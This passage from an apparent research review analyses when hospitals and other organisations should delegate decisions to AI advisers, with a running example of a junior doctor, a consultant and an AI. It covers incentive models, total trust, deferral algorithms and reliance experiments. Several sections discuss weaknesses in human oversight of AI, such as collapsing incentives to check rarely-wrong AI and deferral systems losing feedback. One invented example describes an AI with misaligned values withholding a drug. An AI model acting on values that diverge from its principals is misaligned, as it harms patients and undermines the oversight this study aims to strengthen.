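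At both capabilities in the table, AI authority doubles the chance that neither the AI nor the junior finds an answer. This lowers the hospital's payoff only slightly in the model, because leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0, but an untreated clot is much worse than that. If the payoff for each untreated case were below −0.4 and nothing else changed, the junior should keep authority even when the AI's capability is 0.8.

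The hospital might also do better with no AI. The junior's effort then rises to 1 and the hospital gets 0.80, more than it gets with an AI of capability 0.4, whoever decides. But this depends on the burden of effort being low enough that an unaided junior finds the answer every time. If that burden doubles, an unaided junior finds the answer half the time and the hospital gets only 0.40. An AI with a capability of 0.4 then raises the payoff to 0.56 if the junior decides and 0.544 if the AI does. The capability at which the hospital does better to give the AI authority is still two thirds.

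### Four types of AI

A better AI can make people work less, so the principal may not want the best one available. Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI by who should have authority and whether improving the AI helps the principal.

| Type | Who has authority | When it suits the principal | What the principal does with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The AI is highly capable and has little bias | Improves it until it can replace the human |
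| Augmentation | Human | The AI is fairly weak, the human's interests are close to the principal's, and effort responds little to the AI | Improves it and reduces its bias |
| Unreliable | AI | The AI is fairly strong and the human's interests are far from the principal's, but effort responds strongly to the AI | Keeps it less capable than it could be |
| Antagonistic | Human | The AI is fairly weak and the human's interests are close to the principal's, but effort responds strongly to the AI | Biases it towards options the human dislikes |

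An antagonistic AI motivates people to investigate harder so that they can avoid following its recommendation. For example, a hospital might bias its AI towards treatments that require the junior to sit beside the patient all night. It is hard to imagine the hospital defending this to a family whose relative received the recommended treatment because the junior found nothing better. A deliberately unreliable AI would raise the same difficulty.

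These results also assume that everyone knows the AI's capability, but a hospital may not know how capable the AI is with patients who recently had surgery. The basic model assumes that an informed AI always selects what the principal prefers. The extension to biased AI drops this assumption but assumes that the amount of bias is known.

The model leaves out time, so effort is instantaneous and everyone is always available. The hospital could set E to represent an AI that always answers, but the model cannot represent a consultant who knows more than the junior and may call back in fifteen minutes. It also covers only one decision, so the junior cannot build a reputation or learn for later decisions.

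### Choosing which options others see

The party without authority can leave any payoffs out of its report, but it cannot lie about those it includes, because the other party can verify them.

Suppose a full dose of a drug is worth 10 to the patient, a half dose 8 and no treatment 0. The consultant on the phone knows none of these figures, and the AI's report correctly values the half dose at 8 but omits the full dose. The consultant compares 8 with 0 and approves the half dose. Checking the report would confirm that its contents are accurate but would not reveal the missing option. The consultant has formal authority, but whoever or whatever determined the contents of the report has real authority.

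*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this point to commercial AI systems. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. When the vendor trained the system to be safe and honest, it also limited which recommendations the system can realistically produce. The customer can change the instructions but cannot undo that training.

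Park tested this with management decisions, including 20 scenarios with two options each. After such training, an openly available model from Meta was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The evidence for commercial models is less direct, because researchers cannot compare them with their untrained versions.

A hospital's AI might similarly almost never recommend a dangerous drug soon after surgery, whatever the patient's condition. The consultant would hear about the alternatives and might not realise that the AI had in effect ruled the drug out. The same training may prevent reckless recommendations, so the hospital might not want to remove it. The hospital could instead require every report to list the main treatments for the condition, including those the AI advises against.

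Juniors can control information too. In the worked example, when the AI has authority and a capability of 0.4, the junior finds their own favourite option with probability 0.6, and the hospital's favourite is worth only half as much to them. The junior would be better off with a less capable AI, and so has a reason to give it incomplete notes. Aghion and Tirole found the same incentive among subordinates whose superiors might use information to overrule them.

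The principal can also delegate the decision but remove the most dangerous options first. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory game. Managers could choose a project after hearing from a better-informed worker, let the worker choose, or let the worker choose from a shorter list. Managers who delegated shortened the list more when their interests and the worker's were further apart, as theory predicts. But the gap in interests did not clearly affect whether managers delegated at all, and they often kept the decision. Keeping it did less harm than it might have, because workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided.

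### Who has a reason to check the AI

A junior with formal authority may still accept whatever the AI recommends because checking is tiring. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a rational person does this if the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus a discount for effort. The discount is the effort of working out the answer divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong.

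Suppose the junior would be right 90% of the time after working through the case, the AI is right 85% of the time, and the junior would give up 1 unit of reward to avoid the effort. If the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to 10 units, the effort is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. It would raise accuracy by 5, so the junior follows the AI. If they add up to 100 units, the threshold falls to 1 point and the junior works through the case. High stakes therefore encourage checking only if they change the reward or penalty for the person deciding. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for making decisions independently.

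Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes less effective as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. When an AI rarely fails, reviewers must check many correct answers to find one error, so the pay needed to keep them alert rises sharply. An organisation might rationally give up on human checking or even prefer a less reliable AI.

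*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids incentive collapse, in which the pay needed to keep a person checking an AI's work rises as the AI makes fewer errors. In a simple case, a checker who exerts effort e catches an AI error with probability e, bears a cost of e²/2, and receives a fixed amount per correct answer. To get the checker to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer if the AI's error rate is 10%, 50 if it is 1%, and 500 if it is 0.1%.

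The proposed solution is to plant cases with deliberately wrong AI answers and pay the checker a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of cases are planted and the bonus is 10, the checker again catches half the errors, no matter how rarely the AI errs on its own. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per case.

Yin and colleagues had in mind tasks like labelling data. A hospital could not safely plant a false recommendation about a woman who may be dying. It could instead use the AI's past mistakes in practice cases, which resembles another of their suggestions, but juniors who recognised the practice cases could check carefully only in those. Doctors may also check more than these payment models predict, because they have licences to protect and feel responsible for their patients.

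Even a person who checks sensibly by their own standards may check too little for the institution. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or use the AI's result unchecked. In one example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution.

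Suppose a worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, and the effort of doing the task is equivalent to losing 1.2. Passing the task to the AI would lower the success rate from 75% to 65%, a loss worth 1.4 to the worker, so the worker does it personally. If the AI's success rate improves to 67%, the loss shrinks to 8 percentage points, worth 1.12, and the worker passes on every task unchecked. This slight improvement in the AI therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 67%. The change is abrupt because the worker's best choice switches as soon as the saving in effort exceeds the loss.

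Huang and colleagues also showed how to fit the model to data from a clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% and took about a third less time. Data from one clinician cannot show how common this pattern is, but the model predicts it when someone saves effort by checking too little.

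These models show that AI can weaken effort, but the size of the effect has to be measured. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures it in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, but this did too little harm to justify hiding the predictions, which Athey and colleagues' model suggests a principal might do. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest with its predictions in view. Applying this policy to high-risk decisions would mean allocating authority case by case instead of once for all decisions. The result may not carry over, however, because a wrongly chosen drug does far more damage than a wrong verdict on a factual claim.

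Checking also depends on skill, which people gain partly by making decisions themselves. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, modelled workers whose skill develops as they work and found that more AI assistance can lower productivity. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that would have trained the next generation of experts. They expect people's capacity to verify AI output to become the main limit on how much useful work AI can do, while individual firms still find it profitable to use unverified output. A hospital that let the AI make difficult night-time decisions might see good results for years, then find that its new consultants had rarely made such decisions themselves.

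## Decision theory of trusting an adviser or waiting

Even if everyone on the ward already works as hard as they can, so that incentives for effort don't matter, the hospital must still settle how much it must trust an adviser before letting the adviser decide, and how long a junior should wait for someone better. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, can answer both questions exactly if people can put numbers on what they believe and what they value.

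### Total trust

A consultant going home for the night could leave fixed orders for each patient or let the AI choose when the time comes. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare letting an expert choose to giving someone power of attorney. They ask when it would be rational to do this for every possible decision, so that the consultant would never expect to do better by deciding any of them in advance.

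Their answer is a condition called total trust. Take any quantity X, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital, and any threshold t. The consultant totally trusts the AI if, for every choice of X and t,

E(X | the AI's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

Here E is the consultant's own expected value of X after learning the fact to the right of the bar. X can also be the chance of a clot, in which case a consultant who learned only that the AI put that chance at 80% or more would have to put it at 80% or more too. Dorst and colleagues proved that, when the consultant and the AI value outcomes the same way, it is rational for the consultant to hand every possible decision to the AI if and only if the consultant totally trusts it.

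An invented case shows why a weaker condition would fail. Suppose the AI always estimates that a treatment will add either ten days of life or none, and that the consultant would expect only seven days after hearing an estimate of ten. Another treatment is certain to add nine days. Whenever the AI estimates ten days, it picks the uncertain treatment, which the consultant expects to give the patient two fewer days than the certain one. The consultant would do better to leave a fixed order for the certain treatment.

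*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which total trust holds. There are two possible states, which on the ward could be "clot" and "no clot", and the consultant thinks they are equally likely. The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth −1.

| True state | AI's probability of a clot | AI's expected payoff from giving the drug | AI's expected payoff from withholding it | AI's choice | Actual payoff |
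|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Give | 1 |
| No clot | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Withhold | 1 |

A fixed order either to give the drug or to withhold it has an expected payoff of 0. Letting the AI decide has an expected payoff of 1, because the AI favors the correct choice in both states, even though it is never certain.

In this example, the AI gives a probability of 80% only when there is a clot, so a consultant who heard that figure would be certain of a clot rather than adopt the AI's 80%. Older theories of deference required people to adopt an expert's exact probabilities, which is impossible if the expert might be unsure of its own expertise. Total trust allows for an expert with such doubts.

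The condition is still demanding, and a consultant could easily think it met when it isn't. Checking the AI's probabilities one event at a time is not enough, as a counterexample from Dorst and colleagues shows. It has three possible states, which could be three diagnoses. A treatment is worth 29 under the first diagnosis, −3 under the second and −13 under the third, and the consultant gives these diagnoses probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The consultant therefore expects the treatment to do slight harm, with an expected value of −0.26, but the AI would recommend it whatever the true diagnosis. The consultant should refuse to let the AI make this decision, despite trusting its probability for any single event, in the sense that on learning that the AI's probability was at least some figure, the consultant's own would be at least that figure too.

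Average test scores can mislead in a similar way. Total trust is equivalent to expecting the AI's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues show that expecting the AI to do better on one popular measure, the Brier score, does not guarantee even the weaker, event-by-event kind of trust.

### When the adviser has other aims

The economic models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein treat the agent's bias as known. Herrmann and colleagues let the person delegating be unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its values. They assume that the agent maximises its own expected value, knows its own beliefs and values, and could face a wide range of choices.

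Under those assumptions, plus a technical one about how the AI breaks ties, it is rational to hand over everything only if the AI's preferences pass a strict test. Whenever the consultant would prefer one option to another after learning the AI's exact beliefs and preferences, the AI must prefer it too. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

A modest difference in values is enough to make an AI fail the test. In an invented example, a drug would prevent ten deaths from clots in every 100 patients and cause six fatal bleeds. The hospital counts all deaths equally, so it would give the drug. The AI counts a death caused by treatment as twice as bad as a death from disease, perhaps because its supplier fears lawsuits. It therefore counts the six bleeds as equivalent to twelve deaths from disease, more than the ten prevented, and withholds the drug. The AI's risk estimates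 are already exact, so better information about the risks would not change its decision.

When the drug would cause fatal bleeds in only three of every 100 patients, the AI compares six with ten and gives the drug, as the hospital wants. The hospital could let the AI decide for patients at low risk of bleeding and decide for all other patients itself.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems may not have consistent preferences. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because handing everything over to an agent is hard to justify even when its reasoning is orderly and known.

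### Handing over one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues call a willingness to hand over any decision "universal delegation". "Context-specific delegation" covers one type of decision, or a range of decisions on which the agent does better on average. It requires much less of the agent, which can have faults that don't matter for those decisions.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the AI estimates a 90% chance of a clot for half of all patients and a 10% chance for the rest. In fact, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second have clots. The AI is overconfident, so the consultant can't fully trust its estimates.

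If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the AI is still useful. It chooses correctly for 70% of patients, so its choices have an average value of 0.4, while a fixed order would average 0. Now suppose that giving the drug is worth 1 to a patient with a clot but −4 to a patient without one, and withholding it is worth 0. The AI gives the drug to everyone in the high group, where the predicted average is 0.5 but the true average is −0.5. Across all patients, the AI's choices average −0.25, so a fixed order to withhold the drug, which averages 0, would be better.

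The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but the harm done by one particular mistake differs. In dangerous decisions, one mistake is often worse than the other, so a hospital that trusts an AI because of its record on choices where the possible mistakes are about equally harmful may be wrong to trust it with dangerous ones.

The online essay *local trust*, based largely on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes how someone can trust an expert on one subject and still improve on the expert's judgement. For example, a weather forecaster says there is a 75% chance of rain, and a listener who knows the forecaster is slightly overconfident settles on 70%. The listener would do better to let the forecaster decide than to decide without the forecast, but would do best to hear the forecast, correct it and then decide.

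The theorem about total trust compares the AI with a consultant who has gone home and will not hear its advice. A consultant who does hear the advice can always copy the AI's choice, so a perfectly rational one loses nothing by keeping the decision, provided that listening has no drawbacks, such as delay. The case for letting the AI decide therefore has to rest on the consultant's absence, on the harm caused by delay, or on people using advice badly, which experiments can test.

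In their work on single-subject trust, Dorst and colleagues conjectured that totally trusting an expert on one question is equivalent to being willing to let the expert make every decision that depends on it. They proved that anyone willing to hand over these decisions must totally trust the expert on the question, but not that total trust always justifies handing them over.

An agent may also face different decisions from the person who delegates to it. Herrmann and colleagues use "reach" to mean the set of problems an agent can act on. In one example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values and choose whether to open boxes with uncertain payoffs. Alice can reach three boxes and earns an average of 0.67 per box by opening only those worth opening. Bob can reach the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.9 per box. Alice should let Bob act for her even if he charges a fee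 of 1 each time.

An AI that responds within seconds may have an advantage over a consultant who arrives an hour later, because more treatments are still possible when it responds. Having more options can also be a disadvantage, because some of them may be terrible. For example, an AI that can start an infusion directly could do harm that an AI limited to writing recommendations could not.

A hospital might try an AI on some decisions and compare the results to learn which ones to hand over. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a method for this but warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

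### How long to wait for the senior

None of these results accounts for the time spent waiting. On the ward, the junior can often get a better decision by waiting, but has to judge how long a wait the improvement justifies.

In an invented example, a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units. The senior decides wrongly 4% of the time. The AI adviser is wrong 5% of the time if it is reliable for this kind of patient and 25% if it is not. Let q be the junior's degree of belief that the adviser is reliable. Each hour of waiting adds a loss of 2 units because the patient is slowly getting worse.

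Following the AI at once has an expected loss of 5q + 25(1 − q), or 25 − 20q. Waiting h hours for the senior has an expected loss of 4 + 2h. The junior should therefore wait if h is less than (21 − 20q)/2. The last column below shows this limit for an emergency in which each minute of waiting adds 1 to the expected loss.

| Credence that the AI is reliable (q) | Expected loss from following it now | Longest worthwhile wait at 2 per hour | Longest worthwhile wait at 1 per minute |
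|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 hours | 11 minutes |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
| 0.95 | 6 | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 5 | 30 minutes | 1 minute |

If the patient is stable, even a junior who is certain that the AI is reliable should wait half an hour for the senior, because the senior is slightly better. For the woman with the suspected clot, the same junior should wait only a minute. A fallback rule therefore needs different waiting times for different patients.

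Trusting an AI too much can add more to the expected loss than trusting it too little. Suppose the senior is two hours away and waiting has an expected loss of 8. A junior whose credence is 0.95 expects to lose only 6 by following the AI, so follows it. If the evidence supports a credence of only 0.5, the true expected loss is 15, 7 more than from waiting. If instead the junior's credence is 0.5 but the evidence supports 0.95, the junior waits, with an expected loss of 8 instead of 6.

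Some errors in how much the junior trusts the AI don't change the decision. With the senior two hours away, the junior should follow the AI only if q, the probability that it is reliable, is above 0.85, so a junior who believes q is 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.5 waits either way. Testing the AI would help most when q is near 0.85. At 0.85, learning for certain whether the AI is reliable would reduce the expected loss from 8 to 5.45. At 0.5, it would reduce the loss only from 8 to 6.5, because the junior was probably right to wait anyway.

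How long a junior should wait depends just as much on the senior's reliability. If a consultant woken at three in the morning errs 10% of the time, the longest worthwhile wait becomes (15 − 20q)/2 hours. A junior with a credence of 0.5 should then wait at most two and a half hours, and one whose credence is above 0.75 should not wait at all. A hospital therefore needs to measure its seniors' errors as well as the AI's.

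*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rules for passing control between people and AI agents must also depend on whether an action is reversible. If the consultant can correct a wrong antibiotic in the morning, the loss from an error might be 20 instead of 100. With a credence of 0.5 and a loss of 2 per hour of waiting, the longest worthwhile wait then falls from 5.5 hours to just over one.

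So far the junior has known when the senior will be free, but often nobody knows whether the senior will answer the phone. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes strategies for an AI agent that doesn't know whether a human will respond. Under the strategy "H(5)A", the agent asks a human to decide, waits for up to five units of time, and makes the decision itself if it hears nothing. The time limit makes it safe to ask someone who is very capable but not always available.

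Another invented example shows where such a limit could come from. The junior's credence in the AI is 0.5, so an answer from the consultant is worth 15 − 4 = 11. Each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 1. The consultant's phone has an 80% chance of being on, and if it is, there is a 90% chance of an answer in any five minutes. The chance of an answer in the first five minutes is therefore 72%. Waiting that long has an expected benefit of 0.72 × 11 ≈ 7.9 and reduces the payoff by at most 5, so the junior should call and wait.

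After five minutes without an answer, the chance that the phone is on has fallen to 29%, and the chance of an answer in the next five minutes to 26%. Waiting longer is worth only 2.8, so the junior should act. With a credence of 0.85, an answer would be worth only 4, too little to justify waiting even the first five minutes. This calculation assumes that calling delays treatment. If the junior can phone while the nurse prepares the infusion, the call adds almost no delay and is worth making at any level of trust.

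### A senior with few slots

When the consultant is awake but overloaded, the hospital has to choose which cases get a proper review. The most useful measure is the expected gain from review, which is the expected loss from following the AI minus the expected loss if the consultant decides.

Suppose the consultant can review two of the five invented decisions below. The error rates are the same as before, so the gain is (21 − 20q)/100 times the harm an error would cause. The delay is the same for all five.

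| Decision | Cost of an error | Credence that the AI is reliable (q) | Expected gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | 40 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Clot-dissolving drug | 100 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| Antibiotic | 20 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Sedative | 100 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Intravenous fluids | 10 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The consultant should review the insulin dose and the clot-dissolving drug. Sending every high-stakes case to the consultant would have picked the sedative over the insulin, although the AI is very likely to be right about the sedative. If the consultant instead got the cases where people trusted the AI least, the fluids would have come first, and a mistake there does little harm.

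Cases don't usually arrive all at once, so the consultant needs a threshold for deciding which to review. Suppose one review slot remains and there is a 50% chance that a case with a gain of 6 will arrive later. Keeping the slot free has an expected gain of 3, so the consultant should use it now only for a case with a gain above 3. The antibiotic decision should therefore go ahead without review. The threshold rises as slots run out or as worse cases become more likely.

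### Algorithms that defer to people

Computer scientists have developed "learning to defer" methods, in which an AI system decides some cases and passes others to experts. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) distinguishes this from advising, where a human makes every final decision. A deferral algorithm has authority over every case it does not pass on, and in effect it also chooses which cases those are.

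Early methods generally did not account for experts being busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) make the experts' queue central to the problem. In their model, questions arrive one at a time, and a language model answers each with some level of confidence. The system then either releases the answer or sends the question to the queue.

Let h be the chance that an answer at a given level of confidence is right, and let c be the cost of releasing a wrong one. The best policy is to defer when

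c(1 − h) > M(b)

where b is the number of questions already waiting. M(b) is the full cost of adding one more. It includes the review itself and the extra delay for everything behind it in the queue. As the queue grows, M(b) rises, and the system releases answers that it would have sent for review when the experts were free. This is the consultant's rising threshold in mathematical form.

The penalties set for wrong answers and reviews strongly affect how much risk the system accepts. In the main experiments, the penalty for a wrong answer was four times that for a review, so the best policy never defers an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even if no one is waiting. If the penalty were 100 times that for a review, the limit would be about 98.8%. A hospital that adopted such a system would be deciding how much risk to accept when it entered these numbers, perhaps without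 noticing.

The system can also learn how far to trust the AI only from the cases it sends for review. Once it starts releasing answers at some level of confidence without review, it no longer gets feedback on whether they are right. A few lucky answers early on could therefore lead it to trust the AI indefinitely. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

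They tested it on mathematics problems and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They measured confidence by how often the model gave the same answer in 20 attempts. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of a correct answer had between 20 and 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning algorithm. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the same policy worked about as well as the standard version of the algorithm.

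Both models were small by current standards, so these accuracy figures don't show how well a leading system would do. The warning about confidence still applies to any system that nobody has checked on the cases at hand. The experiments also assumed that experts are always right, which favours deferring to them. Saketos and colleagues add that experts may take longer to review the cases an AI is least sure of.

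Other recent methods deal with different parts of the problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for experts who come and go, such as clinicians on shifts, and whose accuracy may fall as they tire. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) cuts the number of expert judgements to less than 40% of the usual number, but only during training, so it doesn't free any of the consultant's slots at night. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists limits on experts' availability as outside the scope of its analysis. A hospital buying a deferral system would need to ask which of these problems it was built to solve.

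When a human makes every decision, the main constraint is how much attention they can give the AI. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts what the expert already thinks, and that experts spend time resolving the contradiction. They propose that an AI should offer advice only when the expected benefit outweighs the time spent.

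Suppose the AI disagrees with a junior, and accepting its advice would raise the junior's chance of being right by 10 percentage points. If an error causes a loss of 100 units and the junior accepts such advice 60% of the time, speaking reduces the expected loss from error by 6 units. If resolving the disagreement causes a loss of 2 units, the AI should speak. But if the junior accepts such advice only 15% of the time, speaking reduces the expected loss from error by 1.5 units, which is less than 2, so the AI should stay silent.

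Withholding advice that a user is likely to ignore makes sense for routine work, where unwanted alerts use up attention. But for dangerous decisions, it means that the most stubborn juniors receive the fewest warnings. It also leaves no record of the AI's disagreement, which a consultant reviewing the case in the morning might want to see.

### Changing the AI's share of authority

Deferral gives each decision entirely to the AI or entirely to a person. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes dividing authority within a single decision and changing the division as evidence comes in. The formula is

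final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated. The AI's share of authority is α, which lies between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the reference recommendation is 20%, and α is 0.25, then the fund puts 30% into shares.

The model sets α to balance expected returns against several penalties, including one for departing from the reference process and one for the cost of intervening. Another penalty is α multiplied by a measure of the organisation's caution and by Belief-at-Risk, which equals H(1 + D)C. H measures how uncertain the organisation is about the state of the world, D measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects given those beliefs.

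For example, suppose the market is either calm, with a loss of 0, or in crisis, with a loss of 10. An organisation that has steadily put the chance of a crisis at 10% has a Belief-at-Risk of about 0.5. If new evidence suddenly raises its estimate to 50%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 7.6, and the AI's share of authority should fall unless something else offsets the change.

Belief-at-Risk is the product of three terms, and one of them, H, is 0 when the organisation is certain of a crisis. So the penalty oddly disappears in the worst state, however bad the crisis is, though other penalties in the model may still restrain the AI. Dixon says the exact formula is not essential and that other measures of risk could replace it.

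Dixon compared the adaptive policy with five rivals in simulated financial markets:

- Static Delegation, which gives the AI a fixed share
- Confidence Threshold, which relies on the AI's stated confidence
- Reliability-Only, which relies on the AI's track record
- Bayesian Shrinkage, which pulls decisions towards the reference process
- SR11-7 Style, modelled on US banking regulators' guidance about the risks of quantitative models

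All six policies received the same information. Dixon scored them on "governance utility", which rewards useful AI advice and penalises giving the AI authority when the risks are high. Each figure is an average over 100 simulations.

| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian Shrinkage | −0.0016 | Adaptive policy | −0.0022 |
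| Fragile | Adaptive policy | 0.0482 | SR11-7 Style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Adaptive policy | 0.0557 | SR11-7 Style | 0.0077 |
| High | Adaptive policy | 0.0472 | SR11-7 Style | −0.0042 |

The simpler Bayesian Shrinkage policy performed very slightly better than the adaptive policy when the AI was consistently bad. An organisation doesn't need elaborate calculations to keep ignoring a bad adviser. The adaptive policy performed better when the AI's quality was changing or its advice was useful.

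These results are less impressive than they look, because Dixon designed the score and the adaptive policy tries to maximise a similar objective. On the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return relative to risk, the adaptive policy's average rank across the four settings was 3.00, the same as the Confidence Threshold policy's. Dixon aimed to test how authority moves, not to find the best investment strategy, but an organisation would presumably want both.

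Dixon also replayed the policy on historical market data, degrading the AI's output in some runs. The adaptive policy beat the unrestrained AI when the AI was unreliable, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.99 against 0.83, and was slightly ahead when the AI was improving. It fell well behind when the AI was noisy, at 0.53 against 1.22, and when it was highly reliable, at 0.39 against 1.56. In another test, the AI's share of authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as the measured quality of its evidence improved, as the theory predicts, but the Sharpe ratio of the resulting decisions fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

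The formula would also be hard to use on the ward. A fund can hold a mixture of two recommended portfolios, but no one would treat a patient by following a quarter of a recommendation to give a clot-dissolving drug. The hospital could let the AI decide a quarter of cases, but it would have to choose which ones. Dixon's model also assumes that the reference recommendation is always available. If the reference is the consultant's judgement and the consultant isn't answering, setting the AI's share to zero leaves the patient without a decision.

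## Experiments on individual reliance on AI advice

A doctor may give up a right answer after hearing a wrong recommendation from an AI, whereas a perfectly rational doctor would lose only time by hearing the advice. Experiments can measure how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of them study one person deciding alone, which is a junior doctor's situation when the consultant can't be reached.

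### Measuring appropriate reliance

In the standard design, participants give their own answer to a case, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The researchers know the right answer and make sure the AI is wrong in some cases. They need the first answer to distinguish a participant who followed the AI from one who already agreed with it.

Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 invented cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 80 cases, and each doctor would be right in 75 without help.

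| What happened | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor already agreed | 60 | 60 |
| AI right, doctor switched to its answer | 16 | 5 |
| AI right, doctor kept a wrong answer | 4 | 15 |
| AI wrong, doctor kept a right answer | 14 | 3 |
| AI wrong, doctor switched to its answer | 1 | 12 |
| AI wrong, doctor already agreed | 5 | 5 |
| **Final answers that match the AI's** | **82** | **82** |
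| **Final answers that are right** | **90** | **68** |

Each doctor switches to the AI's answer in 17 of 35 disagreements and ends up agreeing with it 82 times. A study that reported only these figures would find the two equally reliant on the AI, even though Doctor A gets 15 more answers right with the advice and Doctor B gets seven fewer.

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that would distinguish these doctors. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's correct advice, which is 80% for Doctor A and 25% for Doctor B. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of cases in which a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong, which is 93% for Doctor A and 20% for Doctor B. Researchers need both measures because a doctor who always followed the AI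 would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

When answers are numbers, researchers often measure how far a person moves towards the advice. If a junior puts the chance of a clot at 40%, the AI says 80% and the junior settles on 60%, the junior has moved half the distance. Average movement has the same weakness as average agreement, because it mixes movement towards good advice with movement towards bad advice.

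The standard design, in which participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, can also change the behaviour it measures. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) lists answering first among the methods researchers use to make people think harder, and notes that such methods reduce reliance on AI. A junior who opens the patient's notes and finds the AI's recommendation at the top has not committed to an answer first, so over-reliance could be worse on the ward than in the laboratory. However, experimenters often plant errors much more frequently than a good AI would make them, which exaggerates the total harm but may also make participants more cautious.

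### Combining people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

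People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

This suggests that a hospital could expect better results from giving an AI adviser to a highly capable consultant than from asking a weak junior to check a highly capable AI. A policy that only required "human oversight" would treat these arrangements alike, because both put a human in charge of an AI's advice. The AI systems in these experiments are several years old. As AI has improved, more decisions have probably moved into the second group, where human involvement tended to lower performance.

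### How wrong advice affects doctors

Randomised trials with planted errors give the clearest evidence about doctors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

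The biased model lowered these clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. An adviser that behaved like the biased model for one patient in five, and like the standard model for the rest, would therefore leave them about as accurate as they were with no AI. A hospital could easily miss this if it tested the AI without clinicians, because the AI might still be right for most patients.

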